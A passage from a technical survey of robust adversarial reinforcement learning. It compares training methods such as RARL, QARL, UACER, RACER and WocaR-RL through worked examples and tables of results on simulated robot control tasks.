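An agent that follows too many reports gives the adversary a reason to swap more. Once the adversary swaps more than half, the agent has a reason to follow fewer, and the cycle continues. Squaring and adding the two equations gives $x'^2+y'^2=(1+4h^2)(x^2+y^2)$, so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+4h^2}$. At $h=0.1$ the distance grows by only 2% per step, but after 100 steps the players have circled the equilibrium about three times and are about seven times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it.

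Taking turns, as in RARL and ATLA, helps a little. If the adversary responds to the agent's new policy instead of its old one, the players keep circling the equilibrium at roughly the same distance. Longer turns make the swings larger. If each player trains to its best response before the other moves, the agent follows every report, the adversary swaps them all, the agent inverts them all, the adversary stops swapping, and the cycle repeats.

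An entropy bonus for the adversary alone can turn the spiral inwards. Near the equilibrium, a bonus with temperature $\tau$ pulls $q$ back towards one half, and the adversary's step becomes

$$y'=y+2hx-4h\tau y$$

For $\tau$ between 0 and 1, each step now multiplies the distance by about $\sqrt{1-4h(\tau-h)}$, so the players converge when $h$ is below $\tau$. At $h=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, the distance shrinks to about an eighth over 100 steps. This linearised calculation is illustrative, not a published result. It assumes exact gradients and holds only close to the equilibrium.

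Lookahead has a similar effect. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained two players on rock-paper-scissors, and the players oscillated between the three moves. When one player's updates accounted for more than about eight of the other's future learning steps, the oscillation died down and the players settled on randomising. In the swap game, anticipating the agent's next step of size $a$ pulls the adversary towards swapping half the time, just as an entropy bonus with $\tau=2a$ would. This is because the adversary's updates then account for the fact that swapping too often will soon teach the agent to invert.

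### Which player should learn slowly

Another common idea is to slow one player down so that the other can keep up. In the swap game, the slow player ends up near the equilibrium. If the agent replies perfectly to a slow adversary, $q$ hovers around one half while the agent flips between following and inverting every report. If the adversary replies perfectly to a slow agent, it swaps everything whenever $t$ is above one half and nothing whenever $t$ is below, so $t$ stays within one step of one half. Since the aim is a robust agent, a fast adversary is the better choice in this game.

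The experiments of Tessler and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their agents did worse when the adversary made most of the updates. The results may differ because returns in the swap game always lie between 0 and 1, which limits the damage even the best adversary can do before the agent reacts, whereas a robot can fall over and stay down.

### An adversary that drives the system out of control

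Joint training can fail even without neural networks. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that RARL can be unstable on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the costs are quadratic.

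A one-dimensional example, constructed for this report, shows what can diverge. A car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane. At each step it steers back by $kx$ and the adversary pushes it out by $lx$, so its next distance is $(1-k+l)x$. The car loses $x^2$ per step for being off-centre and $(kx)^2$ for the effort of steering. The adversary gains what the car loses, minus a penalty of $3(lx)^2$ for the force it uses.

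With no adversary, any $k$ between 0 and 2 brings the car back to the centre, and $k=0.62$ does so with the smallest total loss. If an adversary then trains against this car and reaches $l=0.65$, the car's distance from the centre grows by about 3% per step, and the adversary still gets a net reward of about $0.11x^2$ per step. The distance and the car's total loss grow without limit.

The starting policy therefore matters. When $k$ is below 0.707 or above 1.13, the adversary gains by driving the car away from the centre. Between those values, it loses more by applying the force than it gains. The equilibrium, at $k=0.82$ and $l=0.27$, lies inside this safe range, but the best policy without an adversary lies outside it, so a car that has learned that policy is a bad starting point for training against a fully trained adversary.

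The order of updates also affects stability. If the adversary trains fully before the car adapts, the loss diverges. If the adversary first holds a mild push of $l=0.12$ while the car learns its best reply, the car reaches $k=0.714$, just inside the safe range. If the adversary then changes $l$ in small steps and the car re-optimises after each one, both players reach the equilibrium. This game needs a slow adversary, at least at the start, unlike the swap game, which favoured a fast one.

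### Starting with a nearly random adversary

QARL ("quantal adversarial reinforcement learning"), from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, weakens the adversary at the start of training by making its actions random. Both players learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives them entropy bonuses. The adversary's temperature, which sets the weight of its bonus, starts high and falls during training, so its actions become less random as the agent improves.

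QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a gamma distribution. After each round, it moves this distribution as close as it can to a target just above zero, under two constraints. The agent's expected return must stay above a threshold, and the distribution may not change by more than a KL divergence of 0.5 in one round. On a hopping task with a threshold of 5, the temperature fell while the agent scored above 5 and held steady or rose when it scored below. A higher limit on the KL divergence produced jumps that the agent could not adapt to, and a lower one left the adversary too random at the end. The agent's policy also receives the adversary's temperature as an input.

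In the published settings, the mean temperature starts at 0.05 and the target's mean is 0.001. If the code does not rescale rewards, an adversary at 0.05 chooses a push about seven times as often as one that does 0.1 less damage, which is a small difference on tasks where the agent's value can approach 100. The adversary therefore starts out nearly random only where single pushes make little difference.

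The paper tests QARL on 15 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average change from an SAC agent trained without an adversary. The first column shows results against a new adversary trained against each finished agent. The second shows results with no adversary, but with varied masses, friction and similar properties.

| Training | Under a new adversary | Under changed physics |
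|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT: force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum: force rises on QARL's kind of schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against a side wind controlled by the adversary. The robot trained with RARL settled on a poor policy, while the one trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and push forward with the others. The QARL robot also coped with winds four times as strong as those in training.

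The most informative comparison is with Force Curriculum, which also starts with a nearly harmless adversary and strengthens it as the agent improves, but does so by raising the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature. QARL's large lead over Force Curriculum suggests that it is better to weaken the early adversary by making it random than by limiting its force. A random adversary at full force takes the agent to states that the agent would never reach against a weak one.

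But the adversaries also differed at the end of training. QARL's temperature fell towards zero, while the adversaries in RARL and Force Curriculum used SAC's automatic rule, which adjusts the temperature to keep a policy's entropy near a target. QARL's adversary was therefore probably less random by the end, and this could explain QARL's lead as much as the random start does.

### Limiting the damage instead

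Two 2026 methods change the adversary's allowed actions or its reward so that it doesn't ruin the agent's training signal.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that the same perturbation can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. An agent in an open field can lose nearly all its sensor readings and recover. On a narrow bridge, the same loss makes the crossing impossible however long the agent trains. They therefore limit the damage instead of the size of the perturbation. In every state and for every action, an attack must leave the best policy adapted to it with a value of at least

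$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best achievable value with no attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the worst attack in the perturbation set. At $\alpha=0$ the adversary is unrestricted, and at $\alpha=1$ it can do no damage.

The best policy depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a car can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 with no attack and 0 under the worst attack, or take a detour, which is worth 8 with no attack and 5 under the worst. If the attacks do as much damage as the rule allows, then at $\alpha=0.3$ the bridge is worth 3 and the detour 5.9, so the detour is better. At $\alpha=0.8$ the bridge is worth 8 and the detour 7.4, so the bridge is better. In general, the safer option is better when it improves the worst case by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times what it gives up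 without an attack. Here, that means $\alpha$ below about 0.71. If the perturbation set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the detour loses its advantage and the best policy is the same as with no adversary.

In deep reinforcement learning, the best policy under attack is unknown, so Schott and colleagues substitute a copy of the agent whose weights follow the agent's with a delay. A critic learns to predict this copy's return for each size of perturbation. At every step, the method finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that leaves enough reward, then draws a size at random, usually below that limit. A gradient attack sets the direction, so only the size of the perturbation is random.

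Schott and colleagues tested this only on HalfCheetah, using false observations and three random seeds. They started with an agent that could already run and trained it for 30 million more steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with one constant perturbation size withstood that size but were much less robust to others. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range, and agents trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still at every size tested, including zero. The comparison between constant and random sizes is direct evidence that a stochastic adversary can prevent an agent from specialising, although only for the strength of the attack and on one robot.

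The other method, RACER, comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. Under RARL, a simulated walker spent much of its training near the ground, barely upright and hardly moving, where it could learn little about walking. RACER gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r+R(s)\big)$$

where $r$ is the agent's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to losing control. For the walker, $R$ grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when the body tilts, or when the speed exceeds 2. On a running task, walkers trained this way earned more, and varied less between seeds, than walkers whose adversary ignored risk or attacked harder in risky states.

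The risk term depends on the robot's state, not on the adversary's force, so the adversary loses reward whenever the robot is in a risky state. The paper describes the term as weakening attacks on a robot that is already in trouble, but the formula gives the adversary a reason to keep the robot out of risky states, and even to help it up. An agent trained this way may get less practice at recovering from a near-fall, and the tests do not measure recovery separately.

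### Value estimates that lag behind the opponent

A critic learns from past experience, but the agent needs estimates of what its actions are worth against the current adversary. Off-policy training widens this mismatch because it reuses old experience. QARL's settings allow each player at most 500,000 steps of experience (200 rounds of five episodes, each up to 500 steps), and the replay memory holds a million. Nothing is ever discarded, so at the end of training the agent's critic is still learning from pushes by the untrained adversary of the first round.

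Even a short delay makes the growth much faster when the players circle. If both players in the swap game reply to the other's policy from one step earlier, the same linearised calculation at $h=0.1$ gives growth by a factor of about 140 over 100 steps, instead of seven. A long memory is less harmful than this suggests. A critic trained on the whole history estimates returns against a mixture of all past adversaries, and replying to an opponent's average past play is *fictitious play*, an old method for solving games. This is more like training against a population than replying to a delayed policy.

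Disagreement between critics is a related problem. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy tends to exploit actions that its critic overrates. If an action is worth 100 and the critics rate it 90 and 110, SAC uses 90. The agent's value estimates therefore become more pessimistic as the adversary increases the disagreement between the critics.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, replace the pair with five critics, which start from different random weights and use randomly assigned activation functions. The value of an action becomes

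$$Q=\mu+\beta\,\sigma,\qquad \beta=0.85\,e^{-3n/N}+0.15$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates, $n$ is the current round and $N$ the total number of rounds. The weight $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.19 during training. If the critics rate an action 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, UACER values it at 11.6 at the start and 10.3 at the end, while taking the minimum would give 8. The agent therefore begins by trying actions that its critics disagree about and later relies mostly on the average.

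In tests by Wu and colleagues, this optimistic rule beat three pessimistic ones on all four tasks, and replacing it with the usual minimum hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Results improved with more critics up to about five, then levelled off or declined.

RACER keeps two critics and adds a penalty for disagreement to their training loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}$$

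Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The next table gives returns, averaged over five seeds, under a new adversary trained against the finished agent. UACER and RACER both build on QARL, and the same group ran all these tests.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
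| Cheetah-Run | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 | 9 | 97 | – |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 | 145 | – | 190 |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 | 111 | 335 | – |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | – | 499 |

QARL's advantage over RARL almost disappeared in these re-runs, which used QARL's public code and settings. It leads clearly only on Cheetah-Run. The re-runs make QARL's reported lead look less secure, but six tasks with five seeds cannot overturn an average over 15 tasks with ten seeds, and a group promoting its own methods has little reason to get the best out of a rival. The spread between seeds is also hard to judge, because the two papers report identical baseline figures, but the ± values are labelled standard errors in one and standard deviations in the other.

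UACER's gains are the largest, especially on the two tasks where QARL and RARL mostly failed. RACER's gains are smaller, and on Hopper-Stand its ± value of 191 is as large as its average return. UACER scored higher than RACER on the two tasks where both were tested, although the RACER paper does not include UACER in its comparison.

The penalty on disagreement is unlikely to explain much of RACER's gain. Suppose the critics' estimates for an action are 90 and 110 and the training target is 100. The ordinary squared error pulls each critic towards 100 with a gradient of 20. At the recommended $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the penalty adds a pull of only 0.00001, so it should hardly affect learning unless the code weights it differently from the published formula. The paper's sweep on Walker-Run is consistent with this, since $\lambda$ values of 0, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ gave average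 returns under changed physics of 214, 239, 264, 205 and 216. With ± values of about 50, these differences look more like noise than a trend.

Wu and colleagues also measured instability directly. They tested each agent every five rounds on varied masses and friction, then averaged the percentage drop in its return between consecutive tests.

| Task | SAC, no adversary | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
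| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 60.5% | 56.4% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| Walker-Run | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Hopper-Hop | 33.4% | 30.2% | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| Cheetah-Run | 4.5% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 7.7% |

UACER was the steadiest method on three tasks. The SAC agents, which had no adversary, were about as unsteady as the RARL agents on every task except Cheetah-Run. Much of the instability that these papers attribute to the adversary may therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks or from SAC itself. That would also explain why a better critic helps so much, since five critics should steady training without an adversary too.

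The theory behind UACER adds little. Wu and colleagues state that the method inherits a guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL, MixedNE-LD and QARL, but they also cite the linear-quadratic work showing that RARL can fail to converge. Their own theorem concerns the value estimates, and its proof treats the average of the critics as exactly right. But the mean of five independent, unbiased critics, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, still has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt5$.

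### Self-sabotage in cooperative tasks

RARL's adversary is not part of the robot's task and isn't penalized when the robot falls, so causing a fall is a reasonable strategy. By contrast, when designers train an agent with an adversarial teammate to prepare it for unfamiliar partners, the two share one reward. The easiest way for the teammate to lower that reward is to stop cooperating.

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent picks one of two actions and its teammate can pick a third option that gives both of them −1 whatever the agent does. An adversarial teammate picks that option every time, so every policy earns the agent the same reward and it stops learning. In the cooking game Overcooked, teammates trained to do badly with each other stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish.

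Their remedy is to allow only *rational* adversaries, whose policies are a best reply to at least one possible partner. The −1 option is not a best reply to any partner, so the rule excludes it. The adversary can still pick the action that suits a different partner, which gives the agent something to learn. In the small game's only equilibrium, the agent then plays its two actions with equal probability, which guarantees it an expected reward of 0.5 with any rational teammate.

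Checking every possible partner is impractical, so *rational policy gradient* (RPG) enforces the rule through a third learner, the manipulator. One round works as follows:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much as it can with it.
2. The method looks ahead to the policy the adversary will have after one or more such updates.
3. It pairs this future adversary with the agent and measures the agent's return.
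4. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that this return would have been lower.

The manipulator can influence the agent only by acting as a partner that teaches the adversary incompatible habits. Designers discard the manipulator after training. Its learning rate often has to be much higher than the adversary's, and for one coin-collecting game it was set 80 times as high.

In that game, two players earn a reward when they bring coins of the same colour. An agent trained with an ordinary adversarial teammate learned nothing and scored 0. Adversarial training with RPG produced an agent that scored 0.72 and 0.88 under two rational attacks. An agent trained only with copies of itself scored 0.96 under one of these attacks but 0.16 under the other, so a single attack can miss a serious weakness. In Overcooked, an agent that earned 240 with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with an adversary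 found by RPG. The agent had learned to work with a partner that walked clockwise round the kitchen, but the adversary walked anticlockwise. Real partners might well do that, so this failure is more useful to find than a blocked plate dispenser.

RPG has to compute how one player's behaviour changes another's learning, which is noisy and needs large batches of experience. In one application, adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversaries RPG finds are rational. The method also addresses a different problem from most of the attacks on StarCraft teams. It excludes sabotage, which a team should prepare for if an attacker has taken over a teammate, as in the model of Kazari and Dán.

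### Changing the equilibrium or only the path to it

Some of these remedies help the players reach the solution of the original game. Others change the game so that it has a different solution, and an agent that solves the changed game perfectly may still be weak in the original.

| Remedy | Effect on the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Slower updates for one player | None |
| Lookahead in a zero-sum game | None in the swap game |
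| Critic ensemble, critic consistency | None intended, though biased estimates can shift the result |
| Entropy bonus at a constant temperature | Usually shifts it |
| QARL | Shifts it at first, then nearly restores it as the temperature falls |
| RACER's risk term | Changes it, because the game is no longer zero-sum |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Can change it, because the adversary has fewer attacks |
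| Rational adversaries | Changes it in cooperative tasks, not in zero-sum games |

An entropy bonus can lower the agent's worst-case return, but the swap game doesn't show this because its equilibrium is already at one half, where entropy is highest. Suppose the agent instead earned 3 for inverting a swapped report and still earned 1 for following an honest one. At equilibrium it would follow 75% of reports, for a guaranteed return of 0.75, and the adversary would swap 25%. A bonus with $\tau=0.2$ pushes the adversary to swap more often, and the players settle only when the agent follows 69.5% of reports, which lowers its worst-case return to 0.695. This is the argument for lowering the temperature during training, as QARL does, once the bonus has steadied the players. QARL removes only the adversary's share of the shift, since its agent keeps its own entropy bonus.

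An agent trained against a restricted adversary can lose far more return. In the bridge example, an agent trained against reward-preserving attacks with $\alpha=0.8$ learns to cross, because these attacks always leave the crossing worth at least 8. An unrestricted adversary would then reduce its return to 0, while the detour would have earned 5.

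## Testing the trained agent, and comparing it with training that uses no adversary

An agent's score against its training adversary can mislead, even when that adversary is unrestricted. Over thousands of rounds the agent has adapted to one opponent's behavior, and that opponent may never have learned to attack well. Vinitsky and colleagues found such overfitting when they swapped adversaries between training runs, and ATLA's Ant agent looked robust until Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD.

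### Freezing the agent and attacking it again

In a sound test, the tester freezes the agent and trains new attackers against it from scratch, using several methods, each with several settings and random seeds. The tester then reports the agent's lowest average return against any of them. The report should also include the clean return, because an agent that does nothing useful can be perfectly robust. Naive adversarial training produced such an agent in Walker2d.

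Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the return of agent $\pi$ under adversary $\nu$. If the tester trains attackers $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ and $\nu^*$ is the worst adversary that the perturbation set allows, then

$$J(\pi,\nu^*)\ \le\ \min_i J(\pi,\nu_i)$$

The lowest return found in testing is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. If every attack fails, the agent may be robust or the attackers may be weak.

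Repeating the test at several perturbation sizes catches two further problems. The first is that an agent may be robust only near the size it trained with, like the agents that Schott and colleagues trained at one constant size. The second is that the attackers may be too weak. A larger budget $\epsilon$ still allows every smaller perturbation, so the true worst-case return cannot rise as $\epsilon$ grows. If the measured return rises, the attackers at the larger budget missed a more damaging perturbation.

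Taking the lowest of many averages creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose 100 attackers are equally good and the agent's return has a standard deviation of 800 between episodes. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 113, and the lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 280 below the true value. Testing the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this bias.

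### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how vulnerable an agent that looks strong can be to a new attacker. The attacker plays against the agent in a two-player game between simulated robots. It cannot tamper with the agent's sensors, but each robot observes the positions of the other's joints, so the attacker can influence what the agent sees through its own movements.

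The agents came from another group, which had trained them against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games. The new one won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, where a robot that falls loses, the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three agents it faced fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the new opponent did worse than normal opponents against the other two.

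To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker but won 99% against the contorted one. The contorted poses therefore worked by affecting what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

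Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the contorted blocker, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. The runner was now robust when tested against its training opponent, but a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. The runner had also lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Mixing normal games into the retraining mostly prevented this loss, but a newly trained blocker could still beat the runner.

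The new attacker won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues see some progress in this, because the runner no longer collapsed just from seeing an odd pose, and they suggest that many more rounds might help. One round of retraining is very different from a joint training loop, so the experiment supports testing with new attackers more strongly than it counts against training with them.

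### Rewarding the agent for entropy

The main objection to joint training is that the second learner may be unnecessary. The alternative that takes the least compute is to train the agent alone with an entropy bonus, as SAC does. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proved that this is equivalent to a game against an adversary that chooses the reward function.

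For a single decision at a temperature of 1, the reason is short. Let the adversary pick any probability distribution $q$ over the actions and change the reward for action $a$ from $r(a)$ to $r(a)-\log q(a)$. Then

$$\min_q \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a)-\log q(a)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+H(\pi)$$

because the average of $-\log q(a)$ is lowest when $q$ equals $\pi$, where it is the entropy of $\pi$. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy takes the first 73% of the time. The adversary's reply then makes both worth 1.31, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing. An agent that always took the first action would get just 1, since the adversary could predict it perfectly.

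Eysenbach and Levine's follow-up, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), extends the guarantee to changes in how the environment responds to actions. Neither result covers false observations. An agent can choose randomly between two good actions in every state and still take a disastrous one when its observation is altered. In the VALT experiments, ordinary SAC agents withstood attack on Hopper but collapsed on Walker2d and Ant. Eysenbach and Levine also point out that many researchers test the deterministic version of a policy trained this way, which removes the randomness the argument relies on.

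### Teams that depend less on what they see

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) adapts the idea to teams in which an attacker may take over a member. Its method, MIR3, trains the team with no attacker and subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r_t-\lambda\, I(h_t;a_t)$$

where $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. A robot that copies whichever way its teammate just turned pays a penalty, and whoever controls the teammate also controls the robot. A robot that always turns left pays none. The penalty measures how far the policy strays from the actions the team usually takes. With a uniform distribution in place of those usual actions, it would be an ordinary entropy bonus.

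The paper proves that the penalised reward is a lower bound on a robust objective, which is the sum of the clean return, the average worst-case return over the possible attacks, and entropy terms. But when neither rewards nor entropies are negative, the clean return alone exceeds the penalised reward, so the bound holds even for teams that do badly under attack. The proof therefore supports MIR3 less than it appears to, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

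The MIR3 experiments follow the test described above, but with a single attack method. The experimenters froze each team and trained a new worst-case adversary to control one member, repeating this for each member and five seeds. On six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 was more robust than four methods that prepare for adversaries in training. Three of those methods treat every teammate as a possible adversary, which can make a team too pessimistic. The comparison leaves out population methods such as RAP and ROMANCE. On a task where ten robots must gather in one place, MIR3 took 0.63 seconds per training epoch, against 0.61 for the unprotected algorithm and between 1.57 and 2.82 for the adversarial methods. Real robots running the MIR3 policy received 14% more reward than those running the best alternative.

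In the StarCraft test of the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, performance both with and without attacks collapsed when $\lambda$ rose above 0.0005, because the agents could no longer use their histories at all. According to the paper, training against worst-case adversaries may work better when a team faces only one or a few kinds of threat.

### Smoothness and Theorem 5

For false observations, the main alternative to an adversary is a smooth policy, one that changes little when its input changes little. Its justification is Theorem 5 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues:

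$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\}\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

This is the loose bound from the background section, which limits the adversary's damage to a constant times the largest policy perturbation it can cause.

The constant in the original theorem, $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$, is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and replace the constant with

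$$\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A small example confirms that the original formula is wrong. A car earns 1 per step on the road and −1 per step forever once it enters a ditch. An attack raises its chance of steering into the ditch from 0 to 1% per step. With $\gamma=0.5$, the car loses 0.079 of its return, but the maximum loss is 0.06 under the original formula and 0.08 under the corrected one. At the usual $\gamma=0.99$, the correction only raises the constant from about 19,800 to 20,000, so it makes no practical difference.

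To turn the theorem into SA-PPO's penalty, Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits, and total variation with KL divergence, which is easier to compute. They must also find the worst allowed observation for each visited state. Plain gradient search cannot start at the true observation, because the policy change is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. One solution is to add random noise to the search steps. The other, *convex relaxation*, replaces the search with a layer-by-layer calculation of a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every allowed input, then penalises the worst output in that range. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that outputs $2x-y$ must output something between 0.1 and 0.7. In deep networks these ranges can be much wider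 than the true ones, so the penalty can overestimate the worst policy change.

Smoothness does not have to lower clean return. On Humanoid, whose observation has 376 numbers, the noisy-step version of SA-PPO raised the clean return from 5271 to 6624 and the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6074. However, none of the five attacks in that test was a learned adversary like ATLA's. The guarantee also holds only for changes within the perturbation set, and seeing a blocker lying on the ground instead of standing is a much larger change.

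### When the plan itself is fragile

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that a smooth network may still follow a dangerous plan. Their example has two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both work without an attack, but on the route near the bomb even a very small change in direction is fatal.

Suppose a car can take a cliff road with a return of 10 or a valley road with a return of 8. A steering error of more than 1° sends the car over the edge on the cliff road, for a return of 0, but only lowers the return by 1 on the valley road. If a smoothness penalty cuts the largest error from 5° to 2°, the car can still go over the edge. If the policy is equally smooth on both roads, the penalty is the same on both, so training still leads to the cliff road because its clean return is higher. But if the penalty cuts the largest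 error to 0.5°, the cliff road is safe and the objection fails. Smoothing is enough only if it brings the policy's errors below what its plan can tolerate.

Joint training deals with this by letting the car go over the cliff until it learns to take the valley. Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL, estimates the danger without an attacker. It trains a second critic $\underline{Q}$ on transitions the agent has already collected, with the target

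$$R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some allowed observation could make the agent take in state $s'$. Convex relaxation computes a range that contains this set. If it finds that the car's steering must stay between −3° and 2° for every allowed reading, the critic uses the value of the worst angle in that range, and it does the same with the range at every later step. An exact solution would therefore be a lower bound on the worst-case return, whereas the return under any particular attack is an upper bound. A trained network only estimates that solution, so in practice the lower bound is not guaranteed.

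WocaR-RL then adjusts the policy towards actions with a high value under both critics, so the agent avoids the cliff road. It also adds a smoothness penalty, weighted towards states where the choice of action matters most. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL agents had a 20% higher worst-case return than agents trained jointly with PA-AD, and needed about half the samples and running time. The jointly trained robot had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL robot lowered its body. They suggest that the hopping may reflect overfitting to a specific attacker, though a gait is weak evidence of overfitting.

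### The 2026 regularisation study

Because WocaR-RL includes a smoothness penalty, its results do not show what worst-case values contribute on their own. Andam and colleagues tested the penalty and the worst-case values separately and together. They also tested Radial, which trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its loss. Radial assumes that an attack gives every good action the lowest probability that convex relaxation allows and every bad action the highest.

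The study covers HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d at the usual perturbation budgets. All agents trained for 2 million steps with small networks and no memory. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 of the kind ATLA uses and 432 from robust Sarsa. The attackers covered 776 combinations of settings with three seeds each, and every attacker played 1,000 episodes. Attacking one agent on one robot took about 1,380 hours of processor time.

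Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return across the three kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| Worst-case values | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| Worst-case values and smoothness | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| Radial | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
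| Radial and smoothness | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |

The last three rows are the study's own methods, named for "robustness as a constraint". Ordinary regularisation gives the penalty a fixed weight. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial instead set a tolerance, such as a loss of 20% of the clean return, and raise the weight $\lambda$ whenever the estimated loss exceeds it:

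$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(C-\Delta_{\max})\big)$$

$C$ is an upper bound on the loss, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the tolerance and $\eta_\lambda$ is a learning rate. RaC-SA takes $C$ from the corrected version of Theorem 5, and RaC-Radial takes it from a similar bound that contains Radial's loss. RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

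The automatic adjustment may do less than this suggests. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 per step, the return is 100, so a 20% tolerance is 20. Since the constant in the bound is 20,000, RaC-SA meets its constraint only if false observations change the policy by 0.001 or less on average. The weight may therefore spend much of training at its upper limit, which Andam and colleagues chose by search. They also scale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient, which could explain part of the improvement.

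The results support testing with several kinds of attacker. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three, produced the lowest return in 13 of the 24 cases. PA-AD supplied more than half of the attackers but produced the lowest return in only three cases. However, PA-AD reduced RaC-Mono's return on Walker2d to 1603, while robust Sarsa reduced it only to 2667.

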